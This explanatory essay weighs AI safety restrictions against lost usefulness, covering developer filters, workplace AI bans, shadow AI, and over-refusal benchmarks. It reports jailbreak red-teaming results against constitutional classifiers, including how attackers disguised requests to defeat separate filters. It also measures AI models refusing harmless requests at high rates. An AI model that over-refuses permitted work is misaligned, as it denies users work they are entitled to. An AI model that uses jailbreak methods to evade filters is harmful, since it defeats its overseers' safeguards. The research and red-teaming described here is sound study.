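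If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the stricter filter inconvenienced programmers and directly prevented little harm. It may have helped indirectly, because closing a gap in the safety margin makes it harder for attackers to work their way toward something dangerous. It may also have helped end the suspension, which would make the filter worthwhile for users even if it didn't improve safety.

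A shared measure of severity might have led to a milder response. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If weaker models really could do the same things, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

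### How Anthropic loosened the filters

Anthropic released the retrained biology filter on August 7, 59 days after the launch, once experts inside and outside the company had commented on its new rules. Biology-related fallbacks, which occur when the filter fires, fell by 85%, but that figure doesn't measure how much useful work the filter had prevented. People could now use Fable to interpret lab results or learn biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

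The next version also loosened the cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Within months of the suspension, Anthropic was permitting much of the kind of work that had led to it.

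Anthropic vets professionals who need more than the public filter allows. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, depending on their work. The company developed a similar program with the US government that gives life scientists Mythos 5.1 with only the biology safeguards relaxed. OpenAI is building a program for selected life science institutions and admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends the same general approach for specialized biology software, with developers rating the risk of each tool and checking users more carefully for the riskier ones.

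Vetting works by changing p, the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a virology question is harmful one time in 100,000 when the general public asks it, but one time in 100 million when a vetted laboratory does. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the developer should block the public and answer the laboratory, even though the question is the same.

However, a scientific career doesn't prove good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Vetting also excludes people who could use the model safely but can't easily prove it. When Fable 5.1 launched, only US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, which left out every laboratory abroad.

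### The people who lose from delay

Precaution can also lead to deaths, although nobody can name the people who would have lived. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. The gain was large because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and kept improving.

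Crash data have since given the argument some support. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. Crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than among human drivers in the same areas. Waymo produced the study, and its cars operate only in selected cities, so the result may not hold for other companies or roads. Still, a regulator who had kept these cars off the road until they were nearly perfect would probably have caused injuries.

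A regulator can allow self-driving cars, watch the results and withdraw permission if necessary, because a faulty car harms a few people at a time and investigators can count the crashes. Biology filters are different, because a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon might cause no small accidents first. Early release is therefore a poor way to learn about rare, enormous harms, although it works well for frequent, limited ones.

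The comparison works better for the ordinary health questions that the June filter blocked. A wrong answer about a lab result could harm a patient but not cause a catastrophe, and one of the blocked answers might have led someone to see a doctor sooner.

It is hard to tell how much research the biology block delayed. Anthropic reports that its protein design experts sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which suggests that scientists without access lost a good deal. But the company also says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that policy and operational problems, not scientific ability, account for much of the time it takes to develop a drug. Biologists could still use Opus, too. So two months without Fable probably delayed new medicines by much less than two months.

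### Temporary rules that stay

US airport screeners enforced the shoe-removal rule for 19 years, and research on safety clutter found that organizations add rules more easily than they remove them. If temporary AI restrictions usually last as long, the precautionary argument is much weaker, because it depends on the restrictions being loosened later.

The record since 2025 is mixed. Anthropic removed most of the biology block for the general public within two months. Professional biologists have waited longer. At the June launch, Anthropic expected to admit some of them to a vetted program "in the coming weeks", but it had enrolled only the first participants when it released Fable 5.1 more than two months later.

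The ASL-3 precautions also grew. Anthropic presented them in 2025 as something it might withdraw, and a year later it was blocking far more biology. Its newer models were much more capable, which gave it a reason to do so. But a developer whose models keep improving can always find a reason to postpone loosening its controls, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it keeps them because the threat is growing or out of habit.

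Competition makes a developer less likely than a government agency to keep a useless restriction. Anthropic sells access to its models, and customers who dislike its filters can switch to a competitor. Florêncio and Herley found looser password rules at websites that have to compete for users. A hospital's AI ban or an export control faces little competitive pressure, so a temporary one needs an expiry date more than Fable's filters did.

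### Signs that separate precaution from display

An organization that restricts AI for show gets its reward when it announces the restriction, so it has little reason to spend money narrowing the restriction, to publish the restriction's error rate, or to grant exceptions. An organization that restricts AI as a precaution should want to do all three, and it should be able to say in advance what would persuade it to loosen the control.

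| Sign | What Anthropic did with Fable 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions for loosening | Promised to narrow the filters as soon as possible, without naming a test or date | Weak |
| Money spent on refinement | Doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, then rewrote and retrained the biology filter | Strong |
| Published error rates | Announced how much less often the filters fire, but not what share of harmless requests they block or of harmful ones they miss | Weak |
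| Vetted access | Offered it to cybersecurity organizations from the first day and to biologists months later | Partial |

Anthropic did better on the first sign in 2025, when it named a finding that could lead it to drop the ASL-3 protections. It could have done something similar for Fable by committing to allow a category of biology questions once a filter caught a stated share of harmful test requests. Outsiders could then have seen whether it kept that commitment.

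The missing error rates matter more, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the new biology filter also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the filter "generally" catches such requests, which is too vague for a danger the company considers potentially catastrophic.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a company acted out of precaution. Anthropic earns money when people use Fable, so it would have wanted fewer false positives even if it cared little about safety. But the signs are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was not acting purely for display, because a company that wanted only to look strict would have gained nothing by narrowing its biology filter.

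On balance, the biology block was a defensible precaution when Fable launched. The possible harm was enormous, Anthropic had described how it could happen, and the realistic alternative was to withhold the whole model. The case for July's stricter coding filter is much weaker, because the abilities it was built to block were already available from other models.

Employers can apply the same four signs to their own bans. A ban would fail all four if the employer forbids chatbots "until further notice", has nobody testing an approved tool, keeps no count of the work the ban prevents and allows no exceptions.

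## What people do when AI is forbidden

An employee who loses an approved chatbot may stop using AI or open a free chatbot on a personal phone. The employer can't filter what the employee types there and probably won't know about it. A ban therefore displaces some AI use to places the organization can't see.

Shadow AI means AI tools people use at work without their employer's approval. It includes both tools the employer has forbidden and tools nobody has asked about, so a high figure for shadow AI doesn't necessarily mean people are defying bans.

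### The compliance budget

Sensible employees sometimes ignore security rules. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens of complying, both actual and expected, against the benefits. The paper concludes that workers will put only a limited amount of effort into security, which it calls the compliance budget, and that they increasingly stop complying once they reach that limit. It therefore advises organizations to use this limited effort on the rules that matter most.

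A total ban on AI uses up a lot of people's patience with rules. Someone who writes reports for a living loses time to the ban every day, while a rule against pasting customer records into AI tools gets in the way only when a task involves those records. If the ban exhausts people's patience, they may also become careless about other rules, such as those on passwords.

Seventeen interviews can suggest how people think about rules, but they can't establish how large the budget is or how much of it a ban would use. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke security policies because they saw them as conflicting with their work. Neither study was about AI.

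### When a ban raises the total risk

Suppose 1,000 workers use an approved AI tool and each creates 1 unit of risk, for a total of 1,000. The employer then bans AI. A worker who stops using AI creates no risk, but one who switches to a personal account creates 5 units. If 200 workers switch, the total is 1,000 again, so the ban increases total risk if more than 20% of workers switch to personal accounts.

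If a personal account is r times as risky as the approved tool, the break-even share is 1/r. In the earlier hospital example, r was 10, so the break-even share was 10%. Staff evaded the ban for 30% of tasks, well above that share.

The 5 units are the risk per worker, not per request, and people who have to hide their AI use may use it less. If each request through a personal account is five times as risky but the worker sends only a fifth as many, that worker's risk is still 1 unit. In that case, the ban can't raise the total risk, however many people evade it.

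Researchers have measured only one of these quantities, the share of people who use unapproved tools, and only roughly. Nobody seems to have measured the risk per worker on either kind of account. The security company DigitalXRAID says that a data breach linked to shadow AI costs $670,000 more on average than a standard one. That figure measures the severity of a breach, but estimating r also requires knowing how often each kind of use leads to one.

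### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The best-studied ban on an AI tool is Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and lifted the block later that month after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbors.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studies more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, about half of the usual 2.4%, and then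 recovered. Broader measures of activity didn't change significantly, and programmers who listed no organization showed no effect.

Attempts to evade the block rose at the same time. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a relative 0-to-100 scale, then subsided. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by roughly a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had produced less because they were busy getting around the ban.

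A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. They counted the days on which a programmer did any productive work, such as submitting code, instead of counting releases. They no longer found a drop in output, and the ban had no significant overall effect on its quantity or quality. Ital, where programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), still showed some decline on that measure, but the result weakened after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes.

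Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, even seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. The economists suggest this is because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers that beginners failed to notice. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

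Part of this improvement may be ordinary variation. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier. Although no ban was in force then, the acceptance rate for newer programmers appeared to fall by about half as much as it later rose. Programming assistants have also improved so much since 2023 that losing one today would probably have a different effect.

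The evidence of evasion is stronger than the evidence that output fell, because the second paper also found a sudden jump in VPN searches and Tor use. But neither paper shows what share of ChatGPT's users got around the block. Some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and some Italian programmers didn't need one because the block did not affect GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The economists point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so people probably evaded the block mostly on their own devices and home networks. If so, a ban meant to protect privacy may have moved some work to machines that employers didn't control.

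According to WashU (2023), business researchers in St. Louis and Singapore also studied the Italian ban, using the share prices of Italian firms to estimate what it cost them. Share prices reflect what investors expected and don't show whether employees kept using ChatGPT. *Beyond Code (2025)*, which also uses the Italian ban, notes that Kreitmeir and Raschky's study could not detect longer-term effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* adds that not all the programmers in that study had necessarily been using ChatGPT.

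No newer ban seems to have received a comparable study. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would not suit one, because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, leaving no unaffected group for comparison and no way for people to get around the suspension. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code that July is more promising. More than half of the programmers in the first Italian study listed an organization on GitHub, so researchers might be able to identify Alibaba's programmers there and compare them with those at other Chinese companies.

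### What surveys count as hidden use

In a blog post on September 7, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about shadow AI, which it defines as AI technology that an organization's approved systems and processes do not capture (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *Your policy is why they went around you*). The agency wrote that where security policies can't meet business needs, employees will probably keep adopting new AI services before anyone has assessed them. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that employees often turn to unauthorized tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive.

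The NCSC supported its warning about shadow AI with a finding that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* traces the figure to Microsoft, which sells AI tools that employers approve. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* describes the survey.

Other companies have produced quite different figures. The highest comes from PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). The others come from surveys by the news site Cybernews (covered in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*), the computer maker Lenovo (Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*), and the password software company 1Password (Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New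 Report Finds*).

| Company behind the survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Employees who had ever used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers outside IT at large companies in four countries, April 2026 | AI users who had ever used a tool they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
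| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees | Employees who use AI tools their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organizations, published 2026 | Workers who use AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
| 1Password | 5,200 knowledge workers, 2025 | Workers who had used unapproved AI tools | 27% |

PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical failures, came closest to measuring evasion, because its survey asked about AI tools that respondents believed were forbidden. The 66% who said they had used one include people who tried it once as well as people who use it every day. The figure also excludes everyone who has never used AI at work, including anyone who never used it because of a ban.

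The surveys suggest several reasons for hidden use besides bans. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of respondents said they used consumer tools because they were familiar with them from home, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. Others may not know the rules. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved (Fortune, 2026).

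Survey answers about punishment are hard to reconcile. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of workers who admitted breaking a rule said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. In WalkMe's survey, only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy. The two groups differ, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

Records of actual use don't rely on self-reporting. The security company Harmonic Security analyzed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and found that 64.5% of personal account use was for work, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026). The finding doesn't show whether the employers had banned AI, approved another tool or done nothing.

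Managers are among the heaviest users of unapproved tools. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used them, and 81% of PagerDuty's respondents believed their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the same rules to them differently. If so, the people who impose a ban may lose little by it.

### Whether bans backfire

Companies that sell security services often argue that bans make organizations less safe. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that the organizations with the fewest incidents will be those that offer safe, approved tools, not those with the strictest bans. The break-even example shows how this could happen, but widespread shadow AI doesn't prove that it will, because people also use unapproved tools where employers welcome AI. In 1Password's survey, 73% of workers said their employer encouraged them to experiment with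 AI. In PagerDuty's survey, 87% said leaders trusted employees to work out which tools suited them best.

A ban looks better against an approved tool if some workers would secretly use personal accounts even with the tool available. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 workers would. At 5 units of risk each, they carry 1,500 units, and the other 700 workers, at 1 unit each, carry 700, for a total of 2,200. A ban now raises the total only if more than 440 workers (44%) use personal accounts.

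| Risk of a personal account compared with the approved tool | Break-even share if the approved tool replaces all hidden use | Break-even share if 30% use personal accounts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 65% |
| 5 times | 20% | 44% |
| 20 times | 5% | 33.5% |

A ban may also greatly reduce AI use. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that 83% of Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used one for work, compared with 47% of similar workers without that encouragement. Daily use was 21% and 8%, respectively. The group without encouragement includes people whose employers allowed chatbots or had no policy, so these figures don't measure how many people use AI despite a ban. But use varied widely with the employer's attitude, which would be surprising if workers ignored what their employers wanted.

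Durbin (2025), in *Shadow AI*, reports that 46% of knowledge workers say they would keep using AI if their employer banned it. Even if they all did, the ban would stop the other 54%. If all workers would otherwise use the approved tool, a personal account would have to be more than about 2.2 times as risky as that tool for the ban to raise total risk. If 30% would have used personal accounts anyway, it would have to be more than about 4.4 times as risky. Either ratio is plausible, so a ban could increase risk at one company and reduce it at another.

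Researchers could survey workers under a ban and workers with an approved tool about how often they used personal accounts and what data they entered. Comparing all workers under a ban with all others would be misleading, because some of the remaining bans are in occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice. But in Humlum and Vestergaard's data, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation within an occupation in whether employers encouraged chatbots. If bans vary in the same way, researchers could compare similar workers in the same occupation. Roughly 1,500 of the 25,000 respondents (6%) had employers that prohibited chatbots. Workers under a ban would have more reason to lie, however.

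An employer can estimate how easily its staff could evade a ban. Very few people can switch to a personal account in a secure building where guards keep phones out, so a ban there is unlikely to backfire. In an ordinary office almost anyone can switch, so the employer would do better to ask staff what they use and why, as the NCSC recommends. Many might answer honestly, since only 39% of PagerDuty's respondents would rather use AI secretly than risk hearing that they can't.

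## How blanket restriction distorts the measured cost of safety

Employees who hide their AI use leave gaps in their employer's records, so an employer that bans AI often can't tell how many leaks the ban prevented or how much useful work it stopped. Developers that filter requests have a similar problem. Outsiders are affected too, because people often assume that safety requires all the inconvenience existing restrictions cause. If a restriction fits the threat badly, part of that inconvenience does nothing to improve safety.

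### The price of a dominated filter

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and could use any of three filters. The numbers are invented.

| Filter | Harms stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 1,000 |
| Broad | 95 | 20,000 |
| Refined | 95 | 3,000 |

The burden of extra safety is the number of additional harmless requests blocked for each additional harm stopped. Replacing the loose filter with the broad one stops 35 more harms and blocks 19,000 more harmless requests, or about 543 per harm. Replacing it with the refined filter stops the same 35 harms but blocks only 2,000 more harmless requests, or about 57 per harm. The broad filter therefore blocks 17,000 more harmless requests than the refined one without stopping any more harms. A developer that compares only the loose and broad filters will overestimate the burden of extra safety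 nearly tenfold.

That mistake can lead to too little safety as well as too much restriction. A developer willing to block 200 harmless requests to stop one harm would reject the broad filter and keep the loose one, letting 35 more harms through, even though it would have accepted the refined filter. A developer willing to block 600 to stop one harm would adopt the broad filter and unnecessarily block 17,000 harmless requests.

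*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained using written rules about what to allow and what to block. Testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. After the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless topics and made other changes, a new version refused about 1.74% and, on a sample of the same attacks, stopped more than the prototype had. Anyone who had assumed that this protection required the prototype's refusal rate would have overestimated the necessary rate by a factor of about 25. The testers never attacked the new version directly, though, and might have found weaknesses that the old attacks missed.

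### What an 85% cut in blocks can show

Going from 20,000 blocked requests to 3,000 is an 85% cut, the same percentage Anthropic announced in August 2026 for Fable 5's biology fallbacks. But the announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that either version of the filter misses, and any developer can make a filter block 85% fewer requests by making it less sensitive.

In the table's invented example, the new filter always blocks 3,000 harmless requests, while the number of harms it stops varies.

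| Harms the new filter stops | Price per extra harm stopped, compared with the loose filter | Price per extra harm stopped by keeping the broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 57 | No extra harms stopped |
| 80 | 100 | 1,133 |
| 65 | 400 | 567 |

If the new filter stops 80 harms, keeping the broad filter would stop another 15, but it would block 1,133 more harmless requests for each of those 15. A developer should switch to the new filter if the concern is spam, but keep the broad one if it is a pandemic.

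Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which is some reason to think the filter became more accurate and not just less sensitive. But the 85% figure alone can't show that the new filter is as safe as the old one.

### Strict rules hide what looser ones would do

A strict rule removes the cases that would show whether a looser one was enough. Florêncio and Herley point out that people who run a website with weak password rules can learn from break-ins, while those whose rules stop every attempt to guess a password can't tell whether the rules are slightly or far too strict. Good security practice makes learning even harder, because people who run a site that stores only scrambled passwords can't check whether hijacked accounts had weaker passwords than the rest.

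Herley developed the argument further in a 2016 article on unfalsifiable security claims. No observation can prove that a system is secure, so nothing can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary. A break-in shows that the existing measures are insufficient and can justify adding another, but a year without break-ins can't justify removing one, because that measure may have prevented them. The argument is strongest for rare attacks, because when harms are common, an organization can loosen a control for some users and compare the results.

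Researchers call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant will come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. Similarly, a developer can read a blocked request but can't observe what the user would have done with the answer.

This lack of evidence usually makes a strict rule look better than it is, because people tend to assume that whatever it blocked was dangerous. Compared with no filter, the broad filter blocks about 211 harmless requests for each harm it stops. If reviewers mislabel just 1% of those harmless requests as harmful, they will count 295 harms stopped instead of 95, and the measured ratio will be only about 67 harmless requests per harm.

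### Strict organizations differ from lenient ones

Comparing organizations that ban AI with those that permit it is also misleading, because they differ in other ways. An organization that expects heavy blame for a leak is more likely to ban AI, but also to train its staff and monitor its network. Suppose organizations that permit AI have six leaks a year and those that ban it have two, but the second group's other precautions would have cut leaks to three without the ban. The ban appears to have prevented four leaks when it prevented only one, so its cost per prevented leak looks like a quarter of what it was.

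Measurements of lost usefulness can also make strict rules look less harmful than they are. The websites with the strictest password rules were largely those that lost least by annoying their users, so the losses at such organizations would underestimate the losses from the same rules elsewhere. Fear of blame can instead make a ban look useless, since an organization that looks harder for leaks will record more of them.

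### Hidden use is missing from the records

Hidden use distorts the record of both safety and usefulness. In the hospital example, staff did three in ten tasks on personal phones despite the ban, and the hospital's records wouldn't include those tasks.

| Control | Recorded leaks | Actual leaks | Recorded harmless tasks lost | Actual harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool, patient data blocked | 10 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
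| Total ban that some staff ignore | 0 | 30 | 900 | 630 |

The records make the ban look both safer and more disruptive than it is. When we compare the ban with having no rule and 100 leaks, the two errors happen to cancel out, so the recorded and actual figures both give nine harmless tasks lost per leak prevented.

The errors in the records don't cancel out when the ban is compared with the approved tool. According to the records, the ban prevents ten more leaks than the tool and loses about 86 harmless tasks for each one, which a cautious hospital might accept. In reality, the ban allows 20 more leaks. Because the records make a control that is worse on both measures look safer, the hospital may conclude that safety requires giving up a lot of useful work.

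### One filter, many error rates

A filter's false-positive rate also depends on which requests the developer counts. Sharma and colleagues tested one chemical-weapons filter on several sets of harmless or mostly harmless material, and the results varied. Results for Fable 5's filters varied similarly, according to Anthropic and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

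| Filter | What testers counted | Share blocked or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons filter, 2025 | Ordinary conversations | 0.38% |
| | Undergraduate and school-level chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| | Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| | Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| Fable 5's filters, June 2026 | Sessions | Under 5% |
| | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index | About 8% |
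| | Long tasks in the test Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are all correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A company judging whether a filter will drive away customers needs the rate for all traffic, while a chemist needs the rate for chemistry questions. The filter's burden on users looks small when all traffic is counted, because most people never ask about the filtered subjects, and large when only difficult or borderline questions are counted.

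The result also depends on how blocked questions are scored. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters blocked, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. The lower score might reflect what someone using only Fable through an API would get, but a user who automatically received Opus's answer lost much less.

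### How researchers measure the tradeoff in AI models

Most research on this tradeoff uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. By 2024 the best models could answer nearly all of them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *OR-Bench*, a much larger test of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. They had one AI model write toxic prompts and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. The researchers also kept 600 toxic prompts, so that a model couldn't score well by answering everything.

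Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But if some developers use loose filters and others use broad ones, their models will show a strong correlation even if a refined filter could beat the broad one. The correlation therefore doesn't show that every gain in safety requires more over-refusal.

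Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of instructing four models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35 percentage points more toxic prompts and 55 points more harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20 points more toxic prompts but only 10 points more harmless ones. For each extra percentage point of toxic prompts refused, over-refusal rose about three times as much in GPT-3.5 Turbo as in Mistral Large, so that increase depends on the model as well as the amount of protection.

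OR-Bench can't measure how often models refuse ordinary users, because it deliberately selects borderline prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard set. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since the researchers estimated that up to 1.8% of the prompts their judges approved could still be toxic. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to 1,440 prompts. Models would be especially likely to refuse them, so toxic prompts could make up a larger share of the hard set unless someone removed them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a hand-filtered subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts, which should reduce this problem.

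Newer benchmarks target the border between answering and refusing even more closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used models' internal activity to find harmless prompts near that border. Models refused these prompts much more often than those in the original OR-Bench pool. This makes the test better at finding mistaken refusals but even less representative of ordinary use.

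In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six recent models thousands of prompts from ten benchmarks and had two other models judge each answer. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes leading models.

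Jordan's results also show that a test counting only written refusals can miss most of a system's over-refusal. Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but Anthropic's separate filter stopped another 17.4% before the model could finish an answer. Searching the answers for typical refusal phrases is unreliable too. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all prompts, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway.

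The table compares refusals of harmless prompts from the hard OR-Bench set with refusals of harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. The figures for Opus 5 include the requests its filter stopped.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 91.6% |
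| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The rank correlation in this table is again 0.89, though six models are too few for a precise estimate. But Gemini 3 Flash does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, so GPT-5.6 Sol isn't on the frontier on these tests. The comparison could be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the table omits requests that OpenAI's own filter stopped and counts any answer other than a refusal as a failure to stop harm.

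### Partial answers and safe completions

Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond to a dangerous request but leave out the dangerous part of the answer. OpenAI adopted a training method based on this idea for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier method taught the model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead, penalizing dangerous content according to its severity and rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within those limits. Someone who asks an ambiguous chemistry question might get the general principle and safety advice without a detailed procedure.

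OpenAI reported that this training improved both safety and helpfulness and made the remaining mistakes less severe. If that is right, adding an option between full compliance and refusal improved the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and judging whether a partial answer is dangerous is harder than counting refusals. Several partial answers might also add up to a complete procedure.

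Refusal rates don't measure the improvement when a model gives a safe partial answer instead of refusing. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives such answers to some HarmBench prompts, its score falls even though the answers cause no harm. Benchmarks that include partial answers therefore need to measure how much dangerous information each answer contains and how useful the rest is.

Counting refusals as successful detections can also be misleading. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening genetic sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones. The margins of error for toxins overlap, so Opus may have refused toxins about as often as Sonnet while refusing roughly a sixth as many harmless sequences. But a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized a toxin. The measured detection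 rate changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as detections or left them out.

### Whether newer filters moved the frontier

Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter, described by Sharma and colleagues in 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. It added refusals in 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7%.

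*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. The oldest used separate filters for the user's request and the model's answer, which attackers could defeat by disguising one or both. A newer filter read the request and answer together. To save computing, the next system checked all traffic with a lightweight filter and sent only suspicious exchanges to one that used more computing. The final system replaced the lightweight filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and combined the probe's result with a second filter's for the 5.5% of traffic that looked suspicious.

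| System | Relative computing cost of safeguards | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then combined filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems were safer than the oldest one and refused less, so they appear to have improved the tradeoff between safety and refusals. The final system refused more traffic than either of the two intermediate ones, so it wasn't better than them on both measures. But it took much less compute to run, and a developer may leave a good filter switched off if it takes too much.

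The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the oldest system and one in 198,000 attempts against the final one. If the final system were no better than the oldest, we would expect about four, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the test questions and rewards partway through. Expert attackers outside the main testing program found universal jailbreaks for the system that used a filter requiring little compute followed by one requiring more.

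Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, with the final system. This exaggerates the progress because the first figure is a share of conversations (about 19 of 5,000), while the second is a share of individual queries. A filter has more chances to trigger in a long conversation than on a single query. The two filters also covered different weapons. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

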